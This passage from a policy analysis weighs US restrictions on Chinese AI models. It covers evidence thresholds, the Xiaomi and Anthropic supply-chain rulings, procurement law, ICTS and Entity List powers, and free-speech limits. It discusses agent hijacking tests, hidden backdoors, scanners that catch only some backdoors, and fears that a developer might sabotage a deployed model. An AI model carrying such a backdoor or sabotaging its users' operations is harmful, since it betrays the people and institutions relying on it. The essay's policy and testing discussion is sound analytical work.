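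A government could still ban the models to punish copying, as it might block imports of goods made with stolen designs. Moonshot would lose API customers and licence fees from large companies, but it earns nothing directly from most downloads, so much of the harm would fall on Americans who had copied nothing. Lawsuits or sanctions against the companies responsible would shift more of the harm to the copiers. The House committees' report also treats copying and use separately, with one set of recommendations on penalising illicit extraction and another on finding out which models Americans are running.

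Altering answers, as suggested, could itself create a small risk for users. If an American developer gives a suspected copier subtly worse answers and the copier doesn't notice, the errors may end up in the next Chinese weights, which American companies will then download.

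## Deciding how much evidence a restriction needs

The evidence against Chinese models is solid on some points and missing on others. CAISI has measured how often attackers can hijack DeepSeek's agents, but nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor. Officials still have to decide whether to restrict these models, and how much proof they need depends on the restriction's downsides and how much harm it would prevent.

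### Four levels of evidence

When officials call a product a security risk, they may have shown any of four things. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to prove.

| What officials have established | Example | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion: a state could make the developer help it | Russian agencies could demand Kaspersky's help | A change in who controls the company or in what the product can reach |
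| Weakness: an attacker could exploit the product | The flaws in Huawei's code; the hijacking of DeepSeek's agents | A fix and a new test |
| Behaviour: the product has done something harmful | DeepSeek's app sent South Koreans' prompts to a ByteDance company without consent | An innocent explanation, or proof that it has stopped |
| Intent: someone meant to cause the harm | No public case of a planted backdoor in a Chinese model | Evidence of an accident or of another culprit |

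These levels describe how much officials know about the cause of a harm, not how large the harm is. A parcel-tracking bot with a deliberate political slant does little damage, but an agent that strangers can easily hijack could leak a hospital's passwords even though its developer never intended it.

Much of the exaggeration in this debate comes from presenting one kind of evidence as another, as the House Select Committee did with its heading "Spying".

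### Whether compulsion is enough

The main argument for acting on compulsion alone is that better proof may come too late. If Beijing kept a backdoor in reserve for a war, officials could learn little from years of good conduct beforehand. Meanwhile, more companies would come to depend on the product, as rural phone carriers came to depend on Huawei's equipment. In the Kaspersky and TikTok cases, American judges accepted this kind of reasoning and did not make Congress wait for proof of harm.

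The argument from legal compulsion applies to everything a country makes. Chinese intelligence law covers a company that sells spreadsheet software as much as one that sells AI agents, and no product test can rule out compulsion. Z.ai would be subject to the same law even if it made GLM the hardest model in the world to hijack. A government that looks only at compulsion therefore gives foreign developers no reason to improve their products.

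Other governments can also use the same argument against American companies. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities demand data that American cloud companies store abroad, so a French or Indian official could call those companies a risk too. American companies can challenge such demands in independent courts. That is an important difference, but it may not reassure a government that is on bad terms with the United States.

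A government's power to compel a developer is a good reason for a restriction when the developer has something worth demanding, such as the conversations of DeepSeek's app users. It is a much weaker reason to restrict weights already running in the United States, because Beijing could only demand changes to a future version, which the American user might never install.

### Weighing the evidence against the cost

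A simple rule helps to show how much evidence a particular restriction needs. A government should restrict a product when

*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the harm will happen if the government does nothing, *L* is the loss if it does, *e* is the share of the harm that the restriction would prevent, and *C* is what the restriction would cost. Dividing both sides by *L* × *e* gives the lowest probability that would justify acting, which is *C* / (*L* × *e*).

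The following two cases are invented. In the first, a government agency considers banning Chinese models from its own network. A successful attack would cost $1 billion. Because the agency controls its machines, a ban would prevent 90% of that harm. Switching to other models would cost $5 million. The threshold is therefore $5 million divided by $900 million, or about 0.6%.

In the second case, the government considers banning the models throughout the economy. The possible loss is $50 billion, but the ban would prevent only 30% of it, or $15 billion, because copies would stay in circulation and criminals abroad would ignore American law. The ban would cost businesses $2 billion, so the threshold is $2 billion divided by $15 billion, or about 13%.

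An official who put the chance of harm at 2% in both cases should therefore support the agency's ban and oppose the wider one. The wider ban addresses a possible loss 50 times as large, but it needs much stronger evidence because it costs 400 times as much and is a third as effective.

The threshold depends heavily on how well a ban works. If the economy-wide ban prevented only 10% of the harm, the threshold would rise to 40%. If it prevented less than 4%, the ban would cost more than it saved even if the harm were certain.

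Officials should also compare a ban with milder measures, as well as with doing nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rules on hosting and on agents' tools would prevent 25% of the $50 billion loss and cost $500 million. The rules would be worthwhile if the chance of harm was above 4%. Replacing them with a ban would prevent another 5% of the loss and cost another $1.5 billion, which would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was above 60%.

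### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows *p*. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but there is no such record of governments sabotaging language models. Officials can use the rule only to work out how likely the harm would have to be to justify a restriction, and must then decide whether they believe it is that likely.

The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $50 billion as equal to a certain loss of $500 million. A government may reasonably pay more to avoid the first than the second, especially if the $50 billion loss would be a blackout during a war. But this reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify a ban on almost no evidence.

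People who stop using a Chinese model will use something else, which will have its own risks. If a ban made a company replace GLM-5.2 with an American model that was easier to hijack, *e* would be negative for the risk of hijacking.

Waiting could bring better tests, but it could also make an eventual ban more expensive. If officials expect to learn a lot within a year, a short restriction on new uses may be the better choice, since they can lift it. The rule also doesn't account for who pays. An economy-wide ban would put much of its cost on start-ups and hospitals that had done nothing wrong. Some objections can't be included in *C*, such as those based on a constitutional right to publish or receive information.

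### Xiaomi and the later lists

American courts do not make this calculation. They generally ask whether officials followed the law Congress wrote, respected the Constitution and had enough evidence for their findings. The common "substantial evidence" standard often requires less than people expect. Officials need evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate, even if the judge would have reached a different conclusion.

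The Pentagon failed to meet even that standard in its case against Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker. In January 2021 it listed Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", a designation that would soon bar Americans from buying its shares. When Xiaomi sued, the Pentagon produced only a two-page document to explain the listing, according to Thompson Hine's *Company Designated as a Communist Chinese Military Company Obtains Court Injunction* (2021). According to the Cato Institute, the Pentagon relied on two facts: an award that Xiaomi's chief executive had received and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI.

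In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing with a preliminary injunction on 12 March 2021. He agreed with Xiaomi that the Pentagon had not explained its decision adequately, that the company did not meet the legal definition and that the evidence was too weak. The injunction came three days before the investment ban would have taken effect, according to Steptoe's *OFAC FAQs Confirm the Suspension of the Restrictions on Xiaomi’s Securities*. The Pentagon stopped defending the listing that May, and the court cancelled it with both sides' agreement.

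The law applied only to companies that the Chinese military or government owned or controlled, or that were affiliated with them, and the Pentagon could not show that Xiaomi was such a company. Contreras did not decide whether Xiaomi's phones were safe. Luokung, a Chinese mapping company, won a similar injunction from him two months later.

By then Congress had created a new list with a broader definition, which also covers companies that contribute to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between civilian firms and the army. The Pentagon has done better in court under this law. In 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld its listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and then of DJI. He rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments about DJI, but ruled that there was enough evidence because the state had recognised the company as a technology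 centre and its drones had military uses. Both companies appealed.

The Pentagon had better evidence in the later cases, but the broader definition also gave it less to prove. Congress could further reduce what officials must prove for AI models by restricting every model whose developer is subject to Chinese jurisdiction. Officials would then have to prove little more than where the developer is based, which a company like DeepSeek could hardly dispute.

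### The Anthropic designation

In 2026 two courts reviewed the Pentagon's evidence against an American AI company and reached opposite results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed all lawful uses and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. That afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. He also announced that military contractors could not do any business with it.

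The Pentagon made formal designations under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. Her order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) describes a government record almost as thin as the one on Xiaomi. The whole rationale was in a four-page memo that an official wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged.

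The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that the government did not rebut. Once the company has delivered a model, it cannot access, alter or shut down that model, or see what the Pentagon types into it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. The record contained no explanation of why those tests would be inadequate, and no account of what milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

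The government then backed away from the claim about access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, and it cited the company's criticism in the press as the reason. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and stretched the law beyond its meaning. That law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because the day after the formal designation one of them had told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

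A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

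Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that the majority also saw the designation as a response to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The two rulings can stand side by side because they concern separate decisions under separate laws, a point the government had made to the appeals court, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). In practice the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according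 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court's record in similar cases suggests that it will probably agree to a rehearing, in the view of Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

The judges disagreed partly about how much evidence a fear of sabotage needs. Lin wanted a specific reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model, while the appeals court accepted a reasonable fear that it might. The lower standard has some merit when a military is choosing its own tools. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates real uncertainty for commanders. But according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two of the appeals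 judges suggested at the hearing that AI's unpredictability, together with distrust of the vendor, was reason enough to see a risk. Every large model is unpredictable, so on that view a finding of risk would depend only on distrust of the vendor.

If the appeals ruling survives, the Pentagon should find it easy to keep Chinese models out of its own systems, because Moonshot is a far more obvious suspect than a company in San Francisco. Lin's ruling would not help Moonshot much either. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor, and she relied heavily on constitutional rights that a foreign company with no American presence generally lacks. But her findings about the technology apply to Chinese weights too, because their developers also have no access to copies that someone else runs. Neither ruling supports a ban on private use, since both concerned what the government and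 its contractors buy.

### Evidence that only the judges see

Governments sometimes say that their best evidence is secret. American courts can examine classified files without showing them to the company, and the 2018 procurement law expressly lets them uphold an exclusion using such files. The company then has to answer accusations it has not read, and the judges hear only the government's side. The right that Ralls won covers only unclassified evidence, and the Supreme Court avoided the problem in the TikTok case.

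Some secrecy is unavoidable. If an American spy had learned of an order from Beijing to tamper with Qwen, publishing the details might get the spy killed. But a classified annex does not necessarily contain proof. The records against Xiaomi and Anthropic were much weaker than the public accusations. These may be unusually weak cases, because companies are more likely to sue when they expect to win. Still, nobody outside the government can tell whether the secret files on Chinese AI models are any stronger.

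A government can reduce the problem by publishing an unclassified summary that at least states which level of evidence the government has. "We have seen the developer do this" and "Chinese law would allow this" are very different claims, and saying which one applies would rarely expose a source.

### Whether to test by origin

Two August 2026 articles in Just Security, an online journal on national security law, both argue that the United States should test models before it bans any. They differ on what a model's country of origin should count for after testing.

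MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, wants the government to handle the risk from Chinese models exactly as it handles the risk from others, by requiring every model to pass the same safety tests before it enters the market. MacCarthy (2026) also objects, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, that the government's voluntary review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, whether they come from China or from American companies such as Meta.

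Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes instead that CAISI test Chinese models quickly and publish the results, that its parent agency turn the tests into standards, and that the Commerce Department then use the results to restrict Chinese models. The author, a former State Department official, saw CAISI test R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. The article estimates that a properly funded testing programme would cost $60 million a year. It opposes an immediate ban because a ban could not recall weights already downloaded and would look arbitrary without published evidence.

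That is sensible advice about the order of events, and joint tests with allies would make a restriction harder to dismiss as protectionism. But the article is inconsistent about whether passing the tests would protect a model from a ban. It says that any model that met the standards, American or foreign, would count as safe. It then cites the Kaspersky ban as a precedent, while noting that the ban rested on Russian jurisdiction and access to users' systems, regardless of how well the software performed. A government that followed that precedent could ban a Chinese model even if it had passed every test.

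The article also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That seems premature, because nobody has written the standards and GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it. The article also claims that CAISI has found political slant deepening with every new Chinese model, but CAISI's published figures end in 2025 and show no steady rise.

MacCarthy's proposal has a different weakness, because the same test result can justify different conclusions about different developers. Suppose officials think there is a 0.1% chance that one developer has planted a backdoor and a 10% chance that another has. If both models pass a scan that catches 88% of backdoors, those chances fall to about 0.01% and 1.3%. If any backdoor would eventually cause the full loss, the agency in the invented example, whose threshold is 0.6%, should accept the first model and reject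 the second.

The weight given to a model's origin should therefore depend on how well tests can measure the risk. Testers can measure hijacking fairly directly, and once they have, the developer's nationality adds little information. They cannot yet rule out a well-hidden backdoor, so it is reasonable to consider who built the model and who could pressure the developer. This supports MacCarthy's approach for ordinary business uses and more caution about Chinese models in defence systems or power grids.

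### What result would change either view

Supporters of restriction should be willing to say in advance what standard a Chinese model would have to meet. For hijacking, the standard could be a failure rate no higher than that of the American models the government already allows. For slant, it could be a limit that applies to all models and covers answers in several languages.

For backdoors, the evidence required depends on how likely officials think a backdoor is before the scan. If the agency in the example initially put the chance at 1%, a clean scan would bring the risk below its threshold if the scanner caught at least 45% of backdoors. If the agency started at 10%, the scanner would have to catch about 95%. Researchers would need to show this on models as large as the one under review, with backdoors made by people who knew the scanner and were trying to beat it, and no published scanner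 has come near that standard.

Some supporters would still favour a ban after such a result, because Beijing could order the developer to tamper with the next version. That position is coherent, but more testing of today's models would not settle it, because it depends on what Beijing could order later.

MacCarthy would have most reason to reconsider if someone found a working trigger in a Chinese developer's official release that served the Chinese state, and the mandatory tests had missed it. One such case would justify distrusting the developer's other models. A second case at an unrelated Chinese company would suggest that the state was behind both, which would be a strong argument for treating Chinese models as a class. Poor hijacking scores would not have the same effect, since his tests would already keep models with those scores off the market.

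This argument depends just as much on results for American models, and CAISI has published less about the open-weight ones. If American open-weight models were as easy to hijack as Chinese models of similar ability, that weakness would not justify singling out China.

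## Choosing a legal instrument

A government that finds the evidence strong enough still needs a law that lets it act. In the United States, a governor can ban DeepSeek from state employees' phones by executive order. Stopping a private company from running weights it has already downloaded would probably take an act of Congress, which courts might strike down on free-speech grounds.

| Instrument | Who can use it | Which routes it reaches |
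|---|---|---|
| Ban on government devices | Any government, for its own machines | Mainly the developer's app and API |
| Procurement and contractor rules | Legislatures and the agencies that buy | All four, but only in government work |
| Limits for critical infrastructure | Legislatures and the regulators of each industry | All four, if the rule covers weights |
| Official warning | Almost any agency | All four, but nobody has to obey |
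| Disclosure duty | Legislatures and some regulators | All four; most useful for derivatives |
| ICTS rules | The US Commerce Department | The app and API; downloaded weights are legally uncertain |
| Entity List | A committee of US agencies led by Commerce | Dealings with the developer, not the use of published weights |
| Law against use or download | Congress | All four, within constitutional limits |

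### Government devices

Most of the restrictions on DeepSeek date from the few weeks after R1 made the company famous.

| Place | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | The privacy authority ordered DeepSeek to limit its processing of Italians' data |
| Texas | 31 January 2025 | The governor banned DeepSeek from state devices |
| Taiwan | 31 January to 3 February 2025 | The government barred its agencies, public schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure from using DeepSeek |
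| Australia | 4 February 2025 | The Home Affairs department told federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Several ministries blocked access; DeepSeek suspended new downloads until 28 April |
| New York and Virginia | 10 and 11 February 2025 | The governors banned DeepSeek from state devices |
| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | The government barred state bodies from using DeepSeek's products |

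Only the Italian and South Korean privacy measures restricted what DeepSeek could offer the general public. The others mostly limit what public employees may use at work, and governments could adopt them quickly because an employer can choose its own software. American courts give employers wide discretion over this. In December 2023, a federal judge upheld Texas's ban on TikTok on state devices, even as applied to professors at public universities who wanted to study the app.

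Device bans suit the data risk, since they keep officials' conversations off DeepSeek's servers. But they tend to name one company, so an order against DeepSeek doesn't cover Kimi. Many also leave it unclear whether "DeepSeek" means the chatbot or the weights. The Czech cybersecurity agency's warning, which led to the government's ban, explicitly excluded open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. Australia's order covers "products", which could include a copy running on an agency's own machine.

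### Procurement and contractors

The main federal law on Chinese models is section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The full text is in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. Congress gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove from its systems any AI developed by DeepSeek, by its parent High Flyer, or by a company that High Flyer funds or in which it holds a stake of at least 20%. Contractors may not use such AI in their work for the Pentagon.

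Section 1532 is much less strict with other Chinese developers. The Pentagon only has to "consider" issuing guidance to remove models made by companies that are based in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or that are on certain US government lists. If it issues the guidance, contractors must follow it too. The guidance could therefore cover models from Moonshot and Alibaba, but the section does not itself ban them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section as prohibiting systems from those four countries generally, which is broader than the text. Another section requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek.

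Section 1532 covers both DeepSeek's app and its weights, so it applies even to a copy on a Pentagon server with no internet connection. It also covers "successor" AI, but Congress did not define the word. If an American company retrains DeepSeek's weights and sells the result under its own name, a lawyer could argue either way about whether that model is a successor. The Pentagon can grant waivers for research, testing, counterterrorism and "mission critical functions", so its staff can study the models they have to defend against.

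The Institute for Law & AI compares the DeepSeek ban in section 1532 with the ban Congress imposed on Huawei and ZTE in the 2019 defence act. The Huawei ban went further in one respect, by barring agencies from signing contracts with any company that used the equipment anywhere in its business. Under section 1532, an aircraft maker must keep DeepSeek out of its work on a fighter jet but may use it to write brochures for an airliner. If Congress applied the Huawei rule to Chinese models, any company that wanted to keep its federal contracts would have to stop using them altogether, which would come close to a general ban.

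Congress has also ordered security standards for the AI systems that the Pentagon buys. According to Freshfields, the standards must cover poisoned training data and deliberate tampering. People fear these risks from Chinese models, but such standards can also exclude a badly secured American model.

Two other proposals would extend the procurement rules. Members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, it would have a federal council publish a list of AI from companies tied to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and bar executive agencies from using anything on it. A public list would be easier to update than a law that names companies. The bill seems to have stalled. John Moolenaar, the Republican who sponsored it in the House, was still calling for a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work in November 2026.

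The other is the defence act for 2027. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate's version would consolidate the existing limits on buying from certain countries and require some contractors to disclose details of their operations related to China. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Requiring contractors to report operations in China would not necessarily reveal their use of Chinese models, since a contractor can download Qwen in the United States without dealing with anyone in China.

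### Power grids, hospitals and banks

Taiwan applied its DeepSeek ban to critical infrastructure from the start. The United States has no regulator that can tell every critical infrastructure operator what software to run. The Department of Homeland Security can issue binding orders only to federal agencies, as it did in 2017 when it told them to begin removing Kaspersky software. A US restriction covering all critical infrastructure would therefore need either a new law or separate rules from the regulators of electricity, banking, health care and other sectors.

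States can impose some restrictions. A 2021 Texas law bars businesses from signing contracts that would give Chinese-controlled companies access to critical infrastructure in the state. It would probably stop a power company from connecting its control room to DeepSeek's API, but it would not obviously apply if the company downloaded the weights, because there would be no contract and DeepSeek would have no access.

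A rule for critical infrastructure could easily cover too much. The federal government counts 16 critical sectors, among them food, information technology and commercial facilities such as hotels, so a ban across all of them might reach DoorDash and Airbnb. According to Smalley, the House committees propose a narrower rule that covers "sensitive" functions. That fits the evidence better, since the risk depends largely on what a model can access.

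Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always put a low initial price ahead of security. If he is right, officials will need binding rules for power companies, because advice will not be enough. But the same reasoning applies to cheap, insecure American models.

### Warnings and disclosure

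A government can also publish its concerns and let companies decide for themselves. The September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI is the most prominent official warning about Chinese developers so far, but it concerns copying, not the use of their models. A bill that advanced in Congress that month would have the government promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

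Warnings can be issued quickly, and because they impose no legal duty, companies can rarely challenge them in court. They can still have a large effect. A hospital's lawyers may decide that no saving justifies the risk of having to defend in court a decision to ignore an NSA warning, and an insurer may have the same concern. The companies most likely to respond are the cautious ones, which may already have been running the weights safely on their own servers. Others will keep using the models despite the warnings. The chief executives of the crypto company Coinbase and the AI start-up Lindy publicly promoted Chinese models as a way to cut costs while the House investigation was under way, according to a news report on Slashdot.

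In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may criticise speech they dislike but may not threaten private companies into suppressing it. An agency can therefore tell cloud companies that it distrusts Kimi. But if courts treated publishing weights as speech, the agency could lose in court for hinting that companies still hosting Kimi would face investigations on other matters.

A disclosure duty would require companies to tell customers or the government which models their products contain. The House committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI system, like those some software suppliers already provide for their products. With such a list, Anysphere's customers would have known that Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model before an independent developer discovered it.

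American courts usually accept laws that make companies state plain facts about what they sell, so a disclosure rule carries less legal risk than a ban. It also helps with risks unrelated to China, because a company that learns of a flaw in any base model can check whether it is affected. But the rule depends on each supplier in the chain knowing what the previous one used and reporting it honestly. Congress would also have to decide whether companies must disclose the models theirs were distilled from. If so, many American products might have to list Chinese models, and Chinese products American ones.

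### ICTS rules

Commerce's ICTS rules give officials their broadest existing power over private users. The department can prohibit the purchase, import, installation or use of information technology whose maker is under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. It can act against one company, as it did with Kaspersky, or against a whole class of products. In January 2025, for example, it barred Chinese and Russian software and hardware from internet-connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year.

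On paper, this could cover every route. Commerce could prohibit DeepSeek's app and API, stop cloud companies from hosting its weights and forbid businesses to install them. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the department drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models and circulated them within the administration in the summer of 2025, which suggests that officials had seen this possibility.

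The ICTS rules rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law presidents use for most economic sanctions. But Congress amended it in 1988 and 1994 so that presidents could not use it to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". The exemption covers materials such as publications, films, photographs, artworks and compact discs, whatever their format and whether or not the exchange is commercial. Two federal judges relied on it in 2020 to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, because people use the app to exchange videos and other information across borders.

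It is unclear whether weights qualify for the exemption for informational materials. They resemble a publication in that anyone can copy them for free and researchers study and write about them. But people download them mainly to make a computer do something, as they do with antivirus software. The Treasury, which administers most sanctions, also applies the exemption only to works that already exist in finished form. Published weights would meet that condition, but a chatbot that writes a new answer to every question might not. The exemption may therefore protect downloads better than the API, which officials have more reason to restrict.

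The Commerce Department has already left most open-source software out of its rule on connected cars. But it defined open-source software as software whose source code people can read and change in full, so model weights released without their training data and code might not qualify.

### What an Entity Listing forbids

The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company, and a person who downloads free weights sends the company nothing of value. Officials and journalists often discuss the list as if it banned products. Axios, for instance, overstated its reach when it wrote that listing Chinese AI laboratories would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence.

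In its latest additions to the Entity List, in November 2026, Commerce listed seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand over the risk that they would divert advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to provide them with "all items subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, and Commerce will normally refuse it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). One of the seven is Apex, a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies diverting chips and plans to contest the listing, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*. Because the listings restrict what can be supplied to these companies, they do not affect an American who runs Alibaba's Qwen.

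| What an American does with a listed company's model | Does the listing require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Downloads the published weights and runs them | No |
| Hosts the weights for customers, or sells a product built on them | No |
| Publishes a bug fix or a retrained version for anyone to download | Generally no, because the rules exclude most published software |
| Pays to use the company's API | Not for the payment; possibly for what the user sends |
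| Sends the company private source code, technical data or chips | Generally yes |

People could break the rule in the fourth row without realising it, because "all items subject to the EAR" includes ordinary technology that would need no licence for most other customers. An engineer who pastes unpublished source code or design data into a listed company's API may be exporting it to that company, although asking the same API for a recipe is not an export.

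Z.ai's listing was meant to make it harder for the company to get chips, and it may have done so. But Americans, including the government's own testers, have kept running its new models. Some companies may still avoid a listed developer out of caution, and a listing could make a commercial partnership impractical if the partner had to share private technical information.

Commerce has occasionally tried to stretch export rules to cover use. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate those rules, because Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology. Officials might try the same argument against weights that a Chinese company trained on smuggled chips, but they would first have to explain why a file that anyone can download is subject to American export controls.

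Officials need little evidence for a listing. In the November rule, they cited a "significant risk" of diversion without claiming that any took place. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review. The main restraint is often diplomatic. As of June 2026, an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

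Treasury sanctions would go much further than the Entity List. Americans generally may not pay, serve or otherwise deal with a company whose property the Treasury has blocked, so they could not buy access to its API or negotiate a paid licence. The effect on free weights would again be less certain. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, open-source software that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, but had to clarify that people could still copy its code and post it online. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the parts of Tornado Cash that nobody could alter or control were not property that the Treasury could block. The comparison is imperfect because a Chinese developer still owns the copyright in its weights, but the developer can no more control a downloaded copy than Tornado Cash's creators could control those parts.

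### A law against use or download

Congress could avoid the limits on emergency powers by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok. The TikTok law is a poor fit for chatbots such as DeepSeek, because people mostly use them to talk to a model, not to share content with one another.

The broadest proposal was the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced in January 2025. It would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, exporting American AI technology to China, investing in Chinese AI and doing AI research with Chinese institutions. Since downloading a file from abroad can count as importing it, an American who downloaded DeepSeek's weights could have faced the penalties of export control law, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation.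 The bill has not become law.

The proposal was much broader than the evidence could support. It would have treated a person who ran a small Qwen model on a laptop to sort recipes the same as a company that gave a Chinese AI agent control of a pipeline. A ban on imports could also stop security companies from downloading the models to test them, and most of the public evidence about Chinese weights comes from such tests. Congress would at least need to allow research, as it did in the defence act.

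Like the TikTok law, a less drastic law could apply to the companies that host and distribute the product rather than to individual users. It would cut off the easiest sources of the weights but not affect copies already downloaded.

### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits all of these measures, including any new law, when they apply to private parties. A Chinese developer operating in China could not invoke it, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Hugging Face could, as could an American researcher who publishes a retrained version or a person who only wants to receive the file. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

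Challengers who invoke the First Amendment would first have to persuade a court that sharing weights is a form of speech. The closest cases are about computer code. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the source code of an encryption program was protected expression, although it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one. Another appeals court reached the same conclusion in 2000, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. Weights are harder to defend on that ground, since nobody can read billions of numbers and understand what they mean. The challengers' best answer is probably that researchers publish weights so that others can examine them and build on them, much as they publish data.

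Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate what they do. In 2001 a third appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. In such cases, courts ask whether the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and whether it restricts much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied this test to the TikTok law.

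Courts might uphold a ban on DeepSeek's API because it sends users' data to China, which was also a reason for upholding the TikTok law. Running the weights on computers in the United States need not send any data to China, so the government would have to justify banning that by the risk of hidden behaviour or hacking. It would also have to explain why narrower measures, such as limits on the tools the model can use or rules for sensitive systems, would not be enough.

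A ban would be most vulnerable in court if officials justified it by political slant. It would then restrict a model because of the opinions it spreads, and courts strike down nearly all such laws. Lawmakers who talk most about Communist Party propaganda may therefore be giving the ban's challengers their best evidence. A government can still keep slanted models out of its own offices, since it can choose what it uses.

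A U.S. state that tried to ban Chinese weights for everyone would probably meet the same objections as Montana's total ban on TikTok, passed in 2023. A federal judge blocked that law before it took effect, partly on free-speech grounds and partly because foreign policy belongs to the federal government.

### The debate in the Trump administration

The administration had considered most of these instruments before the public heard about them. According to Axios, officials in 2025 discussed putting several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, and the NSA and the White House cyber office considered an advisory discouraging companies from using the labs' models. The White House also considered an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Nobody can guarantee that a large model has no backdoor,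 so this would have amounted to a ban on hosting. Officials who did not want regulation to slow innovation stopped all of these efforts and Commerce's draft rules.

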